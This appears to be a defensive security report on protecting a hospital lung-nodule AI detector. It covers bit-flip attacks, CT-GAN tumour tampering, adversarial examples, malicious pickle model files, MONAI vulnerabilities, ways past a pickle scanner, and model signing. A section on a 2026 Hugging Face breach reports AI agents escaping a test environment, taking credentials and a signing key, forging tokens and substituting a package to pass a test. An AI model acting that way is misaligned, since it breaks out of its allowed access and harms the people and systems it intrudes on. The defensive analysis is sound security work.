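Flipping one bit can be enough because it can greatly change a weight. In the 16-bit format that many models use, five bits hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies most weights by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which can outweigh the other values in the calculation.

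Lin and colleagues flipped bits in the weights of five well-known models that classify photographs, none of them medical. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight reduced average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. This was the worst result from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were usually enough. Flipping less important bits had almost no effect.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the card repair any single flipped bit and detect two flipped bits in the same small block. All eight flips were single-bit, so ECC would have corrected them. ECC slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and uses about 6.5% of the memory. Many systems leave it off.

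ECC is no longer a sufficient defence on the A6000. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger version of the attack that caused far more bit flips, sometimes several in the same block. With ECC on, the researchers triggered about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card. They also gained full control of the host computer. Three related cards, tested without ECC, were vulnerable too. The A5000 had more than three times as many flips per gigabyte as the A6000, while the A4000 and A4500 had about a third fewer. The attack caused no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards or the other types of memory they tried.

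Bit flips are probably a minor risk for a nodule detector with its own server, because an attacker who can run programs there usually has easier ways to do harm. The risk is greater on a platform where several companies' products share a GPU. The operator should keep ECC on, since it still stops the weaker attack, and avoid sharing the affected cards between companies that don't trust each other. A ruined model would also be easy to notice if the server regularly analysed a test scan with a known answer. Making the detector miss nodules without changing anything else would be much harder for an attacker than ruining the model.

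### Adding and removing tumours

Altering the scan can mislead the radiologist as well as the detector. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues trained two neural networks on scans from a public collection of 888 chest CTs. One network adds tumours to a lung, and the other replaces existing tumours with healthy-looking tissue. Each redraws only a small cube of the scan to match the surrounding anatomy, which takes milliseconds.

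Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy. The researchers then told them about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The attack still succeeded for 60% of the added tumours and 87% of the removed ones.

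These percentages come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives 70% and 90% after the warning, which fits if the researchers averaged in a lung-screening AI as a fourth reader that was always wrong. The AI accepted every added tumour, but the results table shows that it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours were removed from the scans, although the text says it misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered.

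The results after the warning are also less certain because they come from only ten altered scans. The radiologists sometimes took real tumours for fakes, so a hospital that warned its staff about tampering might cause new mistakes. Cruder forgeries were easier to catch. When the researchers pasted saved nodules into ten scans, one radiologist recognised all ten but also rejected three real ones.

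Tampering is more likely to be discovered when it adds a tumour than when it removes one. The radiologists thought about a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and a biopsy would find no cancer. If a tumour has been removed from the scan, the patient goes home, and nobody has a reason to look again until symptoms appear or the next scan is due.

Mirsky and colleagues tested, with a hospital's permission, whether an attacker could reach real scans on its network. They entered the radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the PACS network. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The hospital sent each scan twice, once without encryption and once over TLS, the usual protocol for encrypted connections. The researchers could read both copies. Within ten minutes they had also collected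 the passwords of more than 27 staff members.

This attack took place at one hospital several years ago, and the attackers had to enter the building. Mirsky and colleagues argue that malware in the PACS or a radiologist's viewing software could do the same thing.

They also suggest extortion as a motive, which would fit existing criminal gangs. A gang could alter a few scans and demand payment for revealing which ones. A hospital with untouched backups could find the altered scans by comparing digests, but might have to delay treatment while it did so.

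### Would anyone use an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an image with changes that are too small for a person to notice but mislead a model. Each change is tiny, but there are a great many of them, and the attacker chooses them so that they all push the score in the same direction. Consider a very simple model that multiplies each pixel of a CT slice by a weight and adds up the results. The slice has 262,144 pixels. If the weights have an average size of 0.00001 and the attacker shifts every pixel by 2 HU, the total changes by:

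262,144 × 0.00001 × 2 ≈ 5.2

That would lower a score of 0.9 to less than 0.05 under the usual formula for turning such a total into a score between 0 and 1. A shift of 2 HU is smaller than the ordinary noise in a CT scan. Real networks are more complicated, but many have the same weakness. Such attacks have worked on radiology models whether or not the attacker had access to the weights, according to *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (2025).

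Critics doubt that a real attacker would use adversarial examples. To change the pixels, the attacker must already have access to the inference path, where it is easier to delete the scan or edit the score. An adversarial example also fools only the software. The radiologist can still see the nodule, whereas Mirsky and colleagues' method hides it from both. The changes must also survive preprocessing, and resampling may blur them away.

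The record of real attacks supports this doubt, though it can't rule out future attacks. Rahi and colleagues point out that threat models for clinical AI come mainly from laboratory demonstrations, while the groups that attack hospitals rely heavily on stolen accounts and ordinary system tools. Researchers may also have studied what is convenient to test. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes research on the security of healthcare AI as highly unbalanced in the clinical settings and types of attacker it covers.

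The critics' argument is weaker when the attacker supplies the images legitimately and no doctor checks them. For example, a clinic might send scans to an insurer whose software approves payment for treatment. The clinic controls the images but not the software, so an adversarial example could be its best way to get a false approval. Software that clears normal scans without a radiologist would also be a more attractive target. The nodule detector works alongside a radiologist on scans from the hospital's own scanner, so its manufacturer should probably secure the inference path before spending much on this threat.

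### Editing the result

Changing the detector's output requires no knowledge of machine learning. Someone with write access to the server, the gateway or the PACS could change a nodule's score from 0.91 to 0.12 or delete its mark. The radiologist would see an ordinary scan with one fewer mark. The harm depends on whether the radiologist searches the whole scan or mainly checks the marks.

Checking the weights won't detect an attack that leaves them unchanged. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, demonstrated such attacks on 15 language and vision-language systems, changing the systems' answers through processing scripts and settings files.

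The server's log would still contain the original score of 0.91. If the manufacturer's software compared the log with the results in the PACS every night, it would find the altered score and any results lost to network errors. An attacker who controls the server could also edit the log, so the server should immediately send each new entry to a separate machine.

### Signed images and encrypted connections

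The DICOM standard lets a file carry a digital signature. The scanner signs a digest of the pixels and a chosen set of header fields. If someone edits a tumour out of the image, the signature no longer matches, and the nodule detector or the radiologist's viewer can reject the scan. Header fields outside the chosen set are not protected, so the set should include the patient's identity and the two numbers that convert pixel values to Hounsfield units (HU).

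Mirsky and colleagues call digital signatures the best way to detect their attack. Some PACS vendors offered them in 2019, but the researchers had never seen them used in a PACS. Software that spots forgeries is a less reliable alternative. One method that detects altered photographs from patterns in the camera's noise didn't work on their CT scans without modification, because CT noise forms differently.

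Signatures are awkward in practice because hospitals often have good reasons to change a file. A gateway that removes the patient's name breaks any signature that covers the name, and lossy compression breaks any signature that covers the pixels. The gateway would have to check the scanner's signature first and then sign the new file with its own key. Some older scanners can't sign files, but if the detector accepts unsigned scans from every scanner, an attacker can get an altered scan accepted by deleting its signature. The detector needs a list of the scanners that do sign, so that it can reject unsigned files from them.

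TLS encrypts a scan while it travels between two machines, detects changes made on the way and can let each machine verify the other's identity. Properly configured, it would have stopped the small computer in the hospital test from reading or altering scans. It doesn't protect files stored in the PACS, or scans on a gateway that an attacker controls, because each machine decrypts what it receives. A scanner's signature stays with the file and can reveal changes made in either place, but it doesn't stop anyone from viewing the images.

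In 2019 a PACS supplier with more than 2,000 installations told Mirsky and colleagues that its hospitals did not turn on encryption because "it is not common practice". Some systems didn't support it, and old scanners and databases often prevented its use. More recent figures for internal hospital networks are hard to find. The open DICOM servers found in January 2026 all accepted unencrypted connections, but servers exposed to the internet are probably worse protected than most.

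The manufacturer of the nodule detector can't replace a hospital's old scanners, but it can require TLS for the detector's own connections and sign each result. A viewer that can check signatures would then detect an edited score. The manufacturer should also inspect some of the traffic during installation, because the hospital in the 2019 test was using TLS and its scans were still readable.

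## How can a model file run hostile code?

Some model files contain commands as well as numbers, and loading one can run any commands an attacker has added. These would run before the nodule detector had analysed anything, and could copy scans, steal passwords or edit results. Backdoored weights, by contrast, change the detector's answers without starting a new program, because the server does the same arithmetic with the attacker's numbers instead of the manufacturer's.

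A hostile file can also contain the original weights, unchanged, so the detector would pass every accuracy test while the attacker's program ran alongside it.

### Why loading a pickle runs commands

Most developers of imaging AI work in Python, a programming language with a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. Many of these instructions put a number or a piece of text into memory, but others make Python call a named function.

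In a legitimate model file, the named function might arrange a block of numbers into the weights of one layer. But pickle allows almost any function that Python can find, including those that run operating-system commands. If an attacker names one of these, it runs with all the permissions of the program loading the file. Checking whether the file contains a proper model after loading it doesn't prevent the attack, because the function has already run.

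PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running neural networks, saves models with pickle by default. The manufacturer is probably at greater risk than the hospital, because developers often save time by starting from weights that someone else trained and posted online. If an engineer downloaded and loaded a hostile file, its code could run on a machine that can read all 40,000 training scans. At the hospital, an attacker would first have to get the file onto the server.

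### PyTorch's restricted mode

PyTorch has a restricted loading mode, `weights_only`, that allows only a short list of functions and object types needed to rebuild weights. If a file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error. Developers had to turn this mode on themselves until it became the default in PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025.

In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a crafted model file run code even when loaded in restricted mode, which is meant to prevent this. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier and had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Version 2.6 fixed it.

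Developers can turn off PyTorch's default restricted mode, and some do because an old file won't load otherwise. This mode also has no effect on code that calls Python's pickle functions directly.

### The MONAI vulnerabilities

MONAI (Medical Open Network for AI), an open-source toolkit for medical imaging AI built on PyTorch, has had both kinds of problem. These five vulnerabilities became public between September 2025 and September 2026:

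| Vulnerability | Affected code | What the victim must do | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-58755 | `extractall`, called in many places | Unpack a hostile ZIP archive | 8.8 | 1.5.1 |
| CVE-2025-58756 | Checkpoint loading with `torch.load` | Load a hostile checkpoint (a saved model) | 8.8 | 1.5.1 |
| CVE-2025-58757 | `pickle_operations` | Process data that contains a hostile pickle | 8.8 | 1.5.1 |
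| CVE-2026-21851 | `_download_from_ngc_private` | Download a hostile package from a private area of NVIDIA's model catalogue | 5.3 | 1.5.2 |
| CVE-2026-100846 | Auto3DSeg utilities, probably `algo_from_pickle` | Open a hostile file of saved settings and code | 8.8 | Probably 1.6.0 |

The checkpoint flaw arose because MONAI used restricted mode in one place but not everywhere it loaded checkpoints, according to the project's advisory, republished as GCVE's *GHSA-6VM5-6JV9-RJPJ* (2025). The advisory describes the restricted call as secure, but that was true only with PyTorch 2.6 or later. The `pickle_operations` function called pickle directly, so updating PyTorch would not have helped.

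The two archive flaws involve unpacking ZIP files, not pickle. A file in a ZIP archive can have a name that points outside the destination folder, so unpacking the archive may overwrite a file elsewhere, perhaps a program that the server runs later. MONAI already had a safe unpacking function, but the NVIDIA download code didn't use it, according to releasealert.dev's *CVE History*. Python's ZIP library tries to remove such paths, so these flaws may be harder to exploit than they sound.

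The severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw matters most. OSV's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) shows that the checkpoint flaw's score of 8.8 assumes a network attack that requires no user action, although the advisory describes a user loading a downloaded file. Kodem's *GHSA-QXQ5-QHX6-94QW* gives the `algo_from_pickle` flaw a 7.8, assuming local access and a user who opens the file. The two flaws are about equally dangerous, and their scores differ mainly because of these assumptions.

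### Do the fixes exist?

MONAI's *What's new in 1.5.1* lists security fixes for all three flaws from September 2025, but the public vulnerability records still state that no fixed version is known. That was true when the records were published, but nobody updated the text. One example is *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. vuln.today's *Monai CVE-2025-58756* (2025) gives 1.5.1 as the fix, but its AI-written analysis states that no patch is available.

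MONAI's own advisories are usually the best place to check for fixes, but one wrongly stated that version 1.5.2 had fixed `algo_from_pickle`, a function in MONAI's Auto3DSeg tool, which automates the training of models that outline organs and tumours. SecureLayer7's *MONAI algo_from_pickle() Unsafe Pickle Deserialization RCE (Incomplete Fix)* explains that nobody had changed the file containing that function since July 2024. The advisory had mistakenly cited the fix for an archive flaw. MONAI's *What’s new in 1.5.2* mentions only one security fix, for the NVIDIA download code, so a careful reader could have noticed the discrepancy.

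The real fix came in version 1.6.0. According to MONAI's *What's new in 1.6.0*, Auto3DSeg now saves its files as JSON, a plain-text data format, and the old functions raise an error unless someone sets an environment variable to allow pickle. Within a day of that release, Snyk's *monai@1.6.0* still listed the function as vulnerable. Snyk may not have updated the listing yet, although it would be accurate for anyone who turns pickle back on.

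CVE-2026-100846, published on 27 September 2026, concerns the same Auto3DSeg file and the same type of flaw. It may be a new number for the problem that version 1.6.0 fixed, but no project advisory confirms this. vuln.today also lists CVE-2026-100843 for that file, with a score of 8.5. Until MONAI's developers clarify which flaw each number refers to, a manufacturer can test whether its own installation refuses to load a harmless pickle file.

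vuln.today lists nine other MONAI vulnerabilities from September and October 2026, and six of them affect version 1.6.0. One lets an attacker run code when MONAI loads a hostile "bundle", a package containing a model and its settings. Another, in a tool for training segmentation models, affects versions before 1.6.1. The site's contradictory entry on the checkpoint flaw is a reason to check these version ranges before relying on them.

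Many of the affected functions are for training models or preparing data, so the manufacturer's engineers might use them every day even if the installed nodule detector never calls them. According to Kodem's *GHSA-WG9G-W2J2-8PGR*, before version 1.6.0, MONAI's reader for NumPy files, a common format for storing arrays of numbers, allowed pickle and gave users no way to turn it off. A preprocessed scan saved in that format could therefore have run code.

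### An attack on MONAI Label

vuln.today records public exploit code for the checkpoint flaw but no known attacks. Attackers have, however, exploited a related product, MONAI Label, a server that people use to mark up images for training. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to gain full control of a university's server.

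The vulnerability, CVE-2026-133968, has a severity score of 9.8. It let anyone who could reach the server write files outside the image store without logging in, and the attackers used this to run their own code. The agents managed to write a file this way in about 11 minutes, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026), which cites Amazon's threat intelligence team.

The attack shows that attackers can quickly find and exploit new flaws in imaging AI tools. The manufacturer's annotation company could well run this kind of server. The attack didn't involve a hostile model file, so it isn't evidence that criminals use such files.

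The sources disagree about the fix here too. The Hacker News reported that no patched release existed, Intruder gives 0.8.6 as the fixed version, and Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) recommends 0.8.8. Whichever is right, a server like this shouldn't be open to the internet.

### Formats that leave out the code

Safetensors is a file format designed to store a model's weights without any executable code. The file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists the name, data type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file contains the weights.

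For example, the first layer of the nodule detector might have 64 filters, each covering a cube of 3 × 3 × 3 points in the scan. Stored as 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each, the layer occupies:

64 × 27 × 4 = 6,912 bytes

The header would give the layer's name, its shape and the positions 0 to 6,912. The loader checks that the positions fit the file and copies the bytes into memory. The format cannot name a function, so the file cannot tell the loader to call one.

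Safetensors also leaves out the design of the network. The manufacturer's own program has to build the layers and put the numbers into them, which is less convenient than loading a complete model from one file. Other formats keep more of the model and give an attacker more to work with:

| Format | What the file contains | What a hostile file could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, unrestricted | Weights and calls to functions | Run any command the loading program has permission to run |
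| Pickle, PyTorch's restricted mode | The same, but PyTorch allows only listed functions | Exploit a flaw in the restrictions |
| Safetensors | Weights, with their names and shapes | Change the model's answers; exploit a bug in the loader |
| ONNX | Weights and a description of the calculation | Change the calculation; refer to other files on the disk |
| Compiled engine | Weights and machine code for a particular processor | Run code on the GPU and sometimes on the main processor |

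ONNX is a format for moving models between AI programs. An ONNX file describes the network as a series of standard operations, such as convolution and addition, and the software that runs the model normally performs only operations it already contains. A developer can add custom operations, but the code for them comes in a separate library that the program has to load. An ONNX file can also keep its weights in other files, and some older versions of the ONNX library accepted crafted paths to files outside the model's folder.

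A compiled model, called an engine, is closer to a program than to a data file. TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for speeding up models, produces engines that contain machine code for the GPU. Some can also contain code for the main processor, but TensorRT blocks that code unless the application allows it. A manufacturer that needs the extra speed should protect the engine as carefully as the rest of its software.

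A safe weights format also doesn't protect against hostile settings files. Diffusers, a library for image-generating models, had a safeguard meant to stop unreviewed code in a downloaded model from running. But the library checked the model in one download request and fetched files again in a second, so an attacker could change the files in between. *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes this flaw and two related ones, all fixed in version 0.38.0.

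The security company Palo Alto Networks found that libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple had a similar weakness and could run code hidden in a model's metadata. The developers had fixed the weakness by the end of July 2025, and Palo Alto knew of no attacks as of December 2025, according to TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*.

### Can a scanner find the dangerous files?

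Picklescan, an open-source scanner, reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and checks the functions they refer to against a blocklist of dangerous ones. This catches attacks that use well-known functions and is a quick way to screen many downloaded models.

A blocklist is weak because its developers have to think of every dangerous function in advance. The Hacker News' *Picklescan Bugs Allow Malicious PyTorch Models to Evade Scans and Execute Code* (2025) describes a hostile file that used two ordinary Python modules missing from Picklescan's blocklist. Picklescan reported no issues, but loading the file could read private data and leak it through internet address lookups.

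The security company JFrog found three more ways past the scanner. One got around the blocklist, another gave an ordinary pickle file a PyTorch extension, and the third used a deliberate checksum error in a ZIP archive to stop the scan. Picklescan's developer fixed all three in version 0.0.31, about ten weeks after JFrog reported them.

The extension and checksum bypasses would have worked even with a perfect blocklist, because the scanner and PyTorch handled the same file differently. A clean scan therefore means only that one version of one scanner recognised nothing dangerous. Safetensors' protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks, because the format cannot represent a function call. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loader, but the loader is small and simple compared with all the code that pickle can reach.

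PyTorch's restricted mode is also stronger than a scanner because it blocks every function that isn't on its list of allowed functions, including those nobody thought about.

### What the nodule detector's manufacturer should do

The manufacturer should convert any pickle file it receives before using it, on an isolated machine with no network connection, passwords or patient data. An engineer loads the file there in restricted mode, saves the weights as a safetensors file, copies out only the new file and wipes the machine. If an old file needs unrestricted loading, any hostile code in it can run, but it can't reach passwords or patient data.

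Hostile code on that machine could still alter the weights as they are saved, and conversion would preserve any backdoor already in the model. The engineer should therefore check the layers' names and shapes against the expected design, then test the model as thoroughly as any other model from outside.

On the hospital's server, the detector should load its weights only from safetensors files, its network design from the manufacturer's own code, and its settings from plain data files. The loader must also reject pickle files, because some libraries fall back to pickle when they can't find a safetensors file. An attacker could exploit this by replacing the safetensors file with a hostile pickle file.

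The process that loads the model should have as few permissions as possible, in case the loader has a flaw. It only needs to read the model file and incoming scans and write results to one folder, so it can run without internet access, an administrator's password or permission to change its own program files. A separate process can send the results to the hospital's image archive (PACS), so that hostile code in the loading process can't search the whole archive.

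## How does a device check that it is running the approved model?

A safetensors file can't start a program, but a file with the wrong weights will still load. The nodule detector therefore has to compare the files on the hospital's server with the release that the manufacturer tested and approved before it analyses a scan.

The simplest check, run at every start, compares the digest of the weights file with a value built into the detector's program. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, this takes about a second for a 400-megabyte file. The check works well against disk errors and faulty installations. An intruder can get around it by changing a file that the digest doesn't cover, or by changing both the weights file and the stored value.

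### A manifest for the nodule detector

A manifest is a list of files with a digest for each one. It should cover every file that could change the marks on the radiologist's screen. This invented manifest is for release 17 of the detector, with each digest cut to its first six digits:

| File | What it holds | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| `lung.safetensors` | Weights of the network that outlines the lungs | 4be0a2… |
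| `nodule.safetensors` | Weights of the network that finds nodules | 7c1e95… |
| `preprocessing.json` | Slice spacing and density range | d2380f… |
| `thresholds.json` | Lowest score that produces a mark: 0.50 | a90b6c… |
| `labels.json` | Label map: which output means "nodule" and which "blood vessel" | 15f7d3… |
| `detector.bin` | Program code, including the design of both networks | e86c41… |
| `release.json` | Product name and release number: 17 | 0b94de… |

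Suppose the detector finds five possible nodules in a scan, with scores of 0.97, 0.91, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.55. An intruder opens `thresholds.json` in a text editor and changes 0.50 to 0.95:

| | Approved release | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of `nodule.safetensors` | 7c1e95… | 7c1e95… |
| Digest of `thresholds.json` | a90b6c… | 33f27a… |
| Marks the radiologist sees | 5 | 1 |

If an intruder changes only `thresholds.json`, a check that covers only the weights still passes, but the manifest check fails on the changed file. Swapping two names in `labels.json` could do similar damage by making the detector mark blood vessels and drop nodules.

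The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices could lead manufacturers into this mistake, because it uses "model" only for the mathematical construct that produces a prediction and has a separate term for the software function around it. A manufacturer that promised to verify "the model" in that sense could leave the threshold unprotected.

Some settings can come from outside the release. Many programs let an administrator override a setting with an environment variable, a value that the operating system passes to the program when it starts. The detector should ignore overrides that affect its results. If hospitals have a good reason to adjust the threshold, the manufacturer can put an allowed range in the manifest, for example 0.40 to 0.60, and have the detector reject any value outside it. The checker should also reject any file in the release folder that isn't on the manifest, because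 the program might read it.

### A signature and a release number

An intruder who can edit the threshold can also update the digest in the manifest, so the manufacturer has to sign the manifest. One signature on a file of a few hundred bytes protects the whole release. The checker should verify the signature before it reads anything else in the manifest, since the code that reads it could have a flaw.

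As with the signed list of training scans, a signature doesn't stop an intruder from restoring an old version, such as release 14, which has a decompression flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. The checker therefore keeps the highest release number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. An intruder could edit that number in an ordinary file, but many servers have a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), with counters that can only go up.

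This rule also prevents the hospital from going back to an earlier release for a good reason, such as release 18 missing nodules on scans from one type of scanner. The manufacturer can still allow it by repackaging the release 17 files as release 19, with a new signature.

### Who checks the checker?

An intruder with an administrator's password could replace the checker with a program that approves everything, and could also replace any program added to guard the checker. The chain of checks therefore has to start in a hardware root of trust, which is hardware that an administrator's password doesn't control.

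With secure boot, the server's built-in firmware uses a stored public key to verify the program that starts the operating system. That program verifies the operating system, which verifies the checker, which verifies the manifest. Ordinary servers usually stop verifying at the operating system, so the manufacturer has to add the last two checks.

The TPM can also keep a record of what started. Before each program runs, the one before it sends the new program's digest to the chip, which updates a stored value:

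new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the program's digest)

A program that starts later can add to this record, but it can't choose the resulting value. The chip signs the final value, and a computer elsewhere compares it with the value expected for release 17. A replaced checker would report success on the hospital's server, but its digest would have changed the chip's value before it ran.

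Processing power is unlikely to be an obstacle. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey of microcontrollers, the tiny processors in small devices, that found secure boot practical even where standard network encryption was too demanding. Control of the server is a bigger problem. The hospital may run the detector on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares hardware with others and whose TPM is also software. The manufacturer can list secure boot among its installation requirements, but the hospital's IT department has to turn it on.

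### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

The manufacturer can use an existing signature format, the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format much like the nodule detector's manifest. It lists every file in a package with its digest, and one signature covers the list. The package can include settings files and datasets as well as weights. The signature is a separate file, so the model can be signed without repackaging it.

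The signature file has three layers. The inner layer is a statement that pairs names with digests. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines its format. The middle layer is an envelope that holds the statement and the signature together, so they don't need separate files, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. The outer layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

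OMS reserved a place for extra information, such as notes specific to medicine, but did not yet support it at launch, so the release number should go in a file that the manifest covers, such as `release.json`. The manufacturer still has to write the version rule into its own checker.

A signature proves only that someone used a particular private key. The verifier also has to know whose key it is, and OMS allows several ways to establish that. The manufacturer can build its public key into the detector, or use a certificate in which an authority vouches that the key belongs to the company. It can also use Sigstore, a free signing service that avoids long-lived keys:

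1. An engineer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or the company's own login system.
2. The engineer's computer creates a new pair of keys.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that connects the public key to the engineer's email address and expires after about ten minutes.
4. The computer signs the manifest, sends a record of the signature to a public log and deletes the private key.

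A verifier has to specify the signer's expected email address and identity provider, as the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* do. Anyone with an email account can make a valid Sigstore signature, so a verifier that accepted any valid signature would be almost useless.

The public log, Rekor, records the signature, the certificate and a digest, but not the weights. Its operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without detection. The record helps show that the engineer signed before the certificate expired. The manufacturer can also search the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

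A hospital server can verify all this without internet access because the bundle includes proof of the log entry. The log arranges its entries in a tree of digests, so proving that one entry is among a billion takes only about 30 digests, or less than a kilobyte. The server also needs the public keys of Sigstore's certificate authority and log. An engineer can bring these with the release. When Sigstore replaces them, the engineer can bring the new keys, signed so that the server can check them against the old set. An offline server can't watch the log for suspicious signatures, so the manufacturer has to do that.

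For the nodule detector, a key that the manufacturer controls is probably a better choice than the public Sigstore service. The hospital already has to trust the manufacturer, and the public log would reveal an employee's email address and the date of every signing. But a thief who copied the key could use it without leaving a public trace. Running a private copy of Sigstore, which OMS also supports, avoids most of these problems but takes more work.

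So far, mainly sites that distribute models have adopted model signing. NVIDIA signs each version of the models it hosts in NGC, its online catalogue, when it publishes them. That could help an engineer who starts from one of NVIDIA's pretrained networks. According to OpenSSF, a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signs models automatically during upload. It is unclear how many makers of clinical AI sign their models this way.

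Signing a model at upload is convenient, but the signature can't reveal changes made between training and upload. Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer who helped write the specification, recommends signing a model when it is trained and verifying it every time it is used.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The signature should come from the model's producer instead of the site that distributes it, because intruders can break into the site. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets. They were apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test.

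The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that they found 14 exposed credentials for user accounts with write access to the site. They also changed a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and opened a draft request to merge the change. The request was closed without a merge, and nothing from it reached a release.

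The incident reports describe no changes to anyone's model files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and said that its published software packages had passed verification. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), stated more definitely that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test, and that no other customers' models or packages were affected.

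Someone who downloaded an unsigned model that weekend had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation. A digest on the same site would have added little, since an intruder might have replaced that too. The user could have checked the file without waiting for the investigation if the producer had signed it and the user had obtained the public key from another source.

The agents did substitute a package inside OpenAI's own network, by getting a server that stored copies of outside software to save their package under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other program had used the substituted package. The same could happen to a manufacturer that keeps local copies of pretrained models. Checking the original producer's signature at each use would expose the swap.

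### What does a valid signature leave unproven?

A valid signature proves where a release came from and that it is unchanged, but not that its training data was clean. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) distinguishes between an integrity claim, in which a named party vouches for a model with a certain digest, and a provenance claim, which describes how the model was produced. The manufacturer of the nodule detector could sign a provenance claim for each release that contains the digest of its signed list of training scans. If one hospital later turned out to have supplied poisoned scans, the manufacturer could use these claims to identify which releases were trained on them. But it could also sign such a claim without knowing that the scans were poisoned.

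### Looking after the keys

Anyone who can use the manufacturer's private key can sign a malicious release that every hospital will accept. In one example from OpenAI's report, agents copied the key that a software server used to sign administrators' access tokens, and forged tokens with it. Six days later, agents in a separate test found the key in a readable part of the server's storage, along with the material needed to decrypt it, and regained control.

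A hardware security module would prevent this kind of copying because it signs data internally and never releases the private key. *model-signing 1.1.1*, a version of OpenSSF's signing tool, can work with such devices. An intruder on the engineer's computer could still send the module a malicious manifest to sign, so the manufacturer should require two people to approve each manifest after comparing it with the release that passed testing.

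Using two levels of keys also helps. A root key stays in a safe, disconnected from any network, and signs only certificates for the release keys that engineers use. The detector contains the root's public key. When the manufacturer changes its release key each year, the new release arrives with a new certificate, and nothing else on the hospital's server has to change.

If a thief gets a release key, the manufacturer uses the root key to sign a revocation notice, and each server stops accepting the stolen key. The genuine release 17 was also signed with the stolen key, so the manufacturer has to sign it again with a new key and send the new signature with the notice. Otherwise, the notice would shut down every detector at its next check. A server can trust a signature dated before the theft only if an independent timestamp or log confirms the date, because the thief can write any date on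 a forgery.

Hospitals without internet access are harder to protect. An offline server will accept releases signed with the stolen key until the notice revoking that key arrives on a memory stick. A thief could also number a forged release 9,999, and the version rule would then reject the real release 18 as older. The manufacturer therefore needs a way to reset the version counter, authorized by the root key. Losing the root key would be worse, because someone might have to visit every hospital to install a new one. A second copy should be kept in a safe at another location.

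### Changes after the check

A device can check a file and still load a different one if someone replaces the file in between. The Diffusers library described earlier had this problem. Researchers measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between its two download requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. The attack worked only on a first download, but someone who controlled a popular model could briefly swap its settings and attack some of its users. The developers fixed the flaws by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

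The nodule detector can avoid the gap by reading each file into memory once, then calculating the digest and loading the model from those same bytes. Many loaders instead "map" a large file, fetching parts of it from the disk only when the program needs them. The digest may then cover one version of the file while the model uses another.

To catch changes in GPU memory that error correction doesn't repair, the detector can copy the weights back from the GPU at intervals and compare their digest with the digest it computed right after loading them. It can't always use the digest in the manifest, because some software rearranges the weights as it loads them. Copying 400 megabytes takes well under a second, so an hourly check is practical. If the detector handles ten scans an hour, a change would affect about ten patients before the check found it.

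Reloading the verified files every night removes any change in memory, whether or not a check has detected it. Neither checking nor reloading helps if an intruder controls the checker.

### Engines compiled at the hospital

The manufacturer may want to compile the model into an engine to make it run faster. An engine usually works only with a particular GPU type and compiler version. Hospitals buy different hardware, so some manufacturers would compile the model during installation. The compiler tries several ways of doing each calculation and keeps the fastest, so even two identical servers can produce engines with different digests. The device therefore cannot check its engine against a digest that the manufacturer computed beforehand.

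If the manufacturer supports only a few types of GPU, it should compile, test and sign an engine for each one. The hospital's server then checks the engine like any other file, and nobody compiles anything on site.

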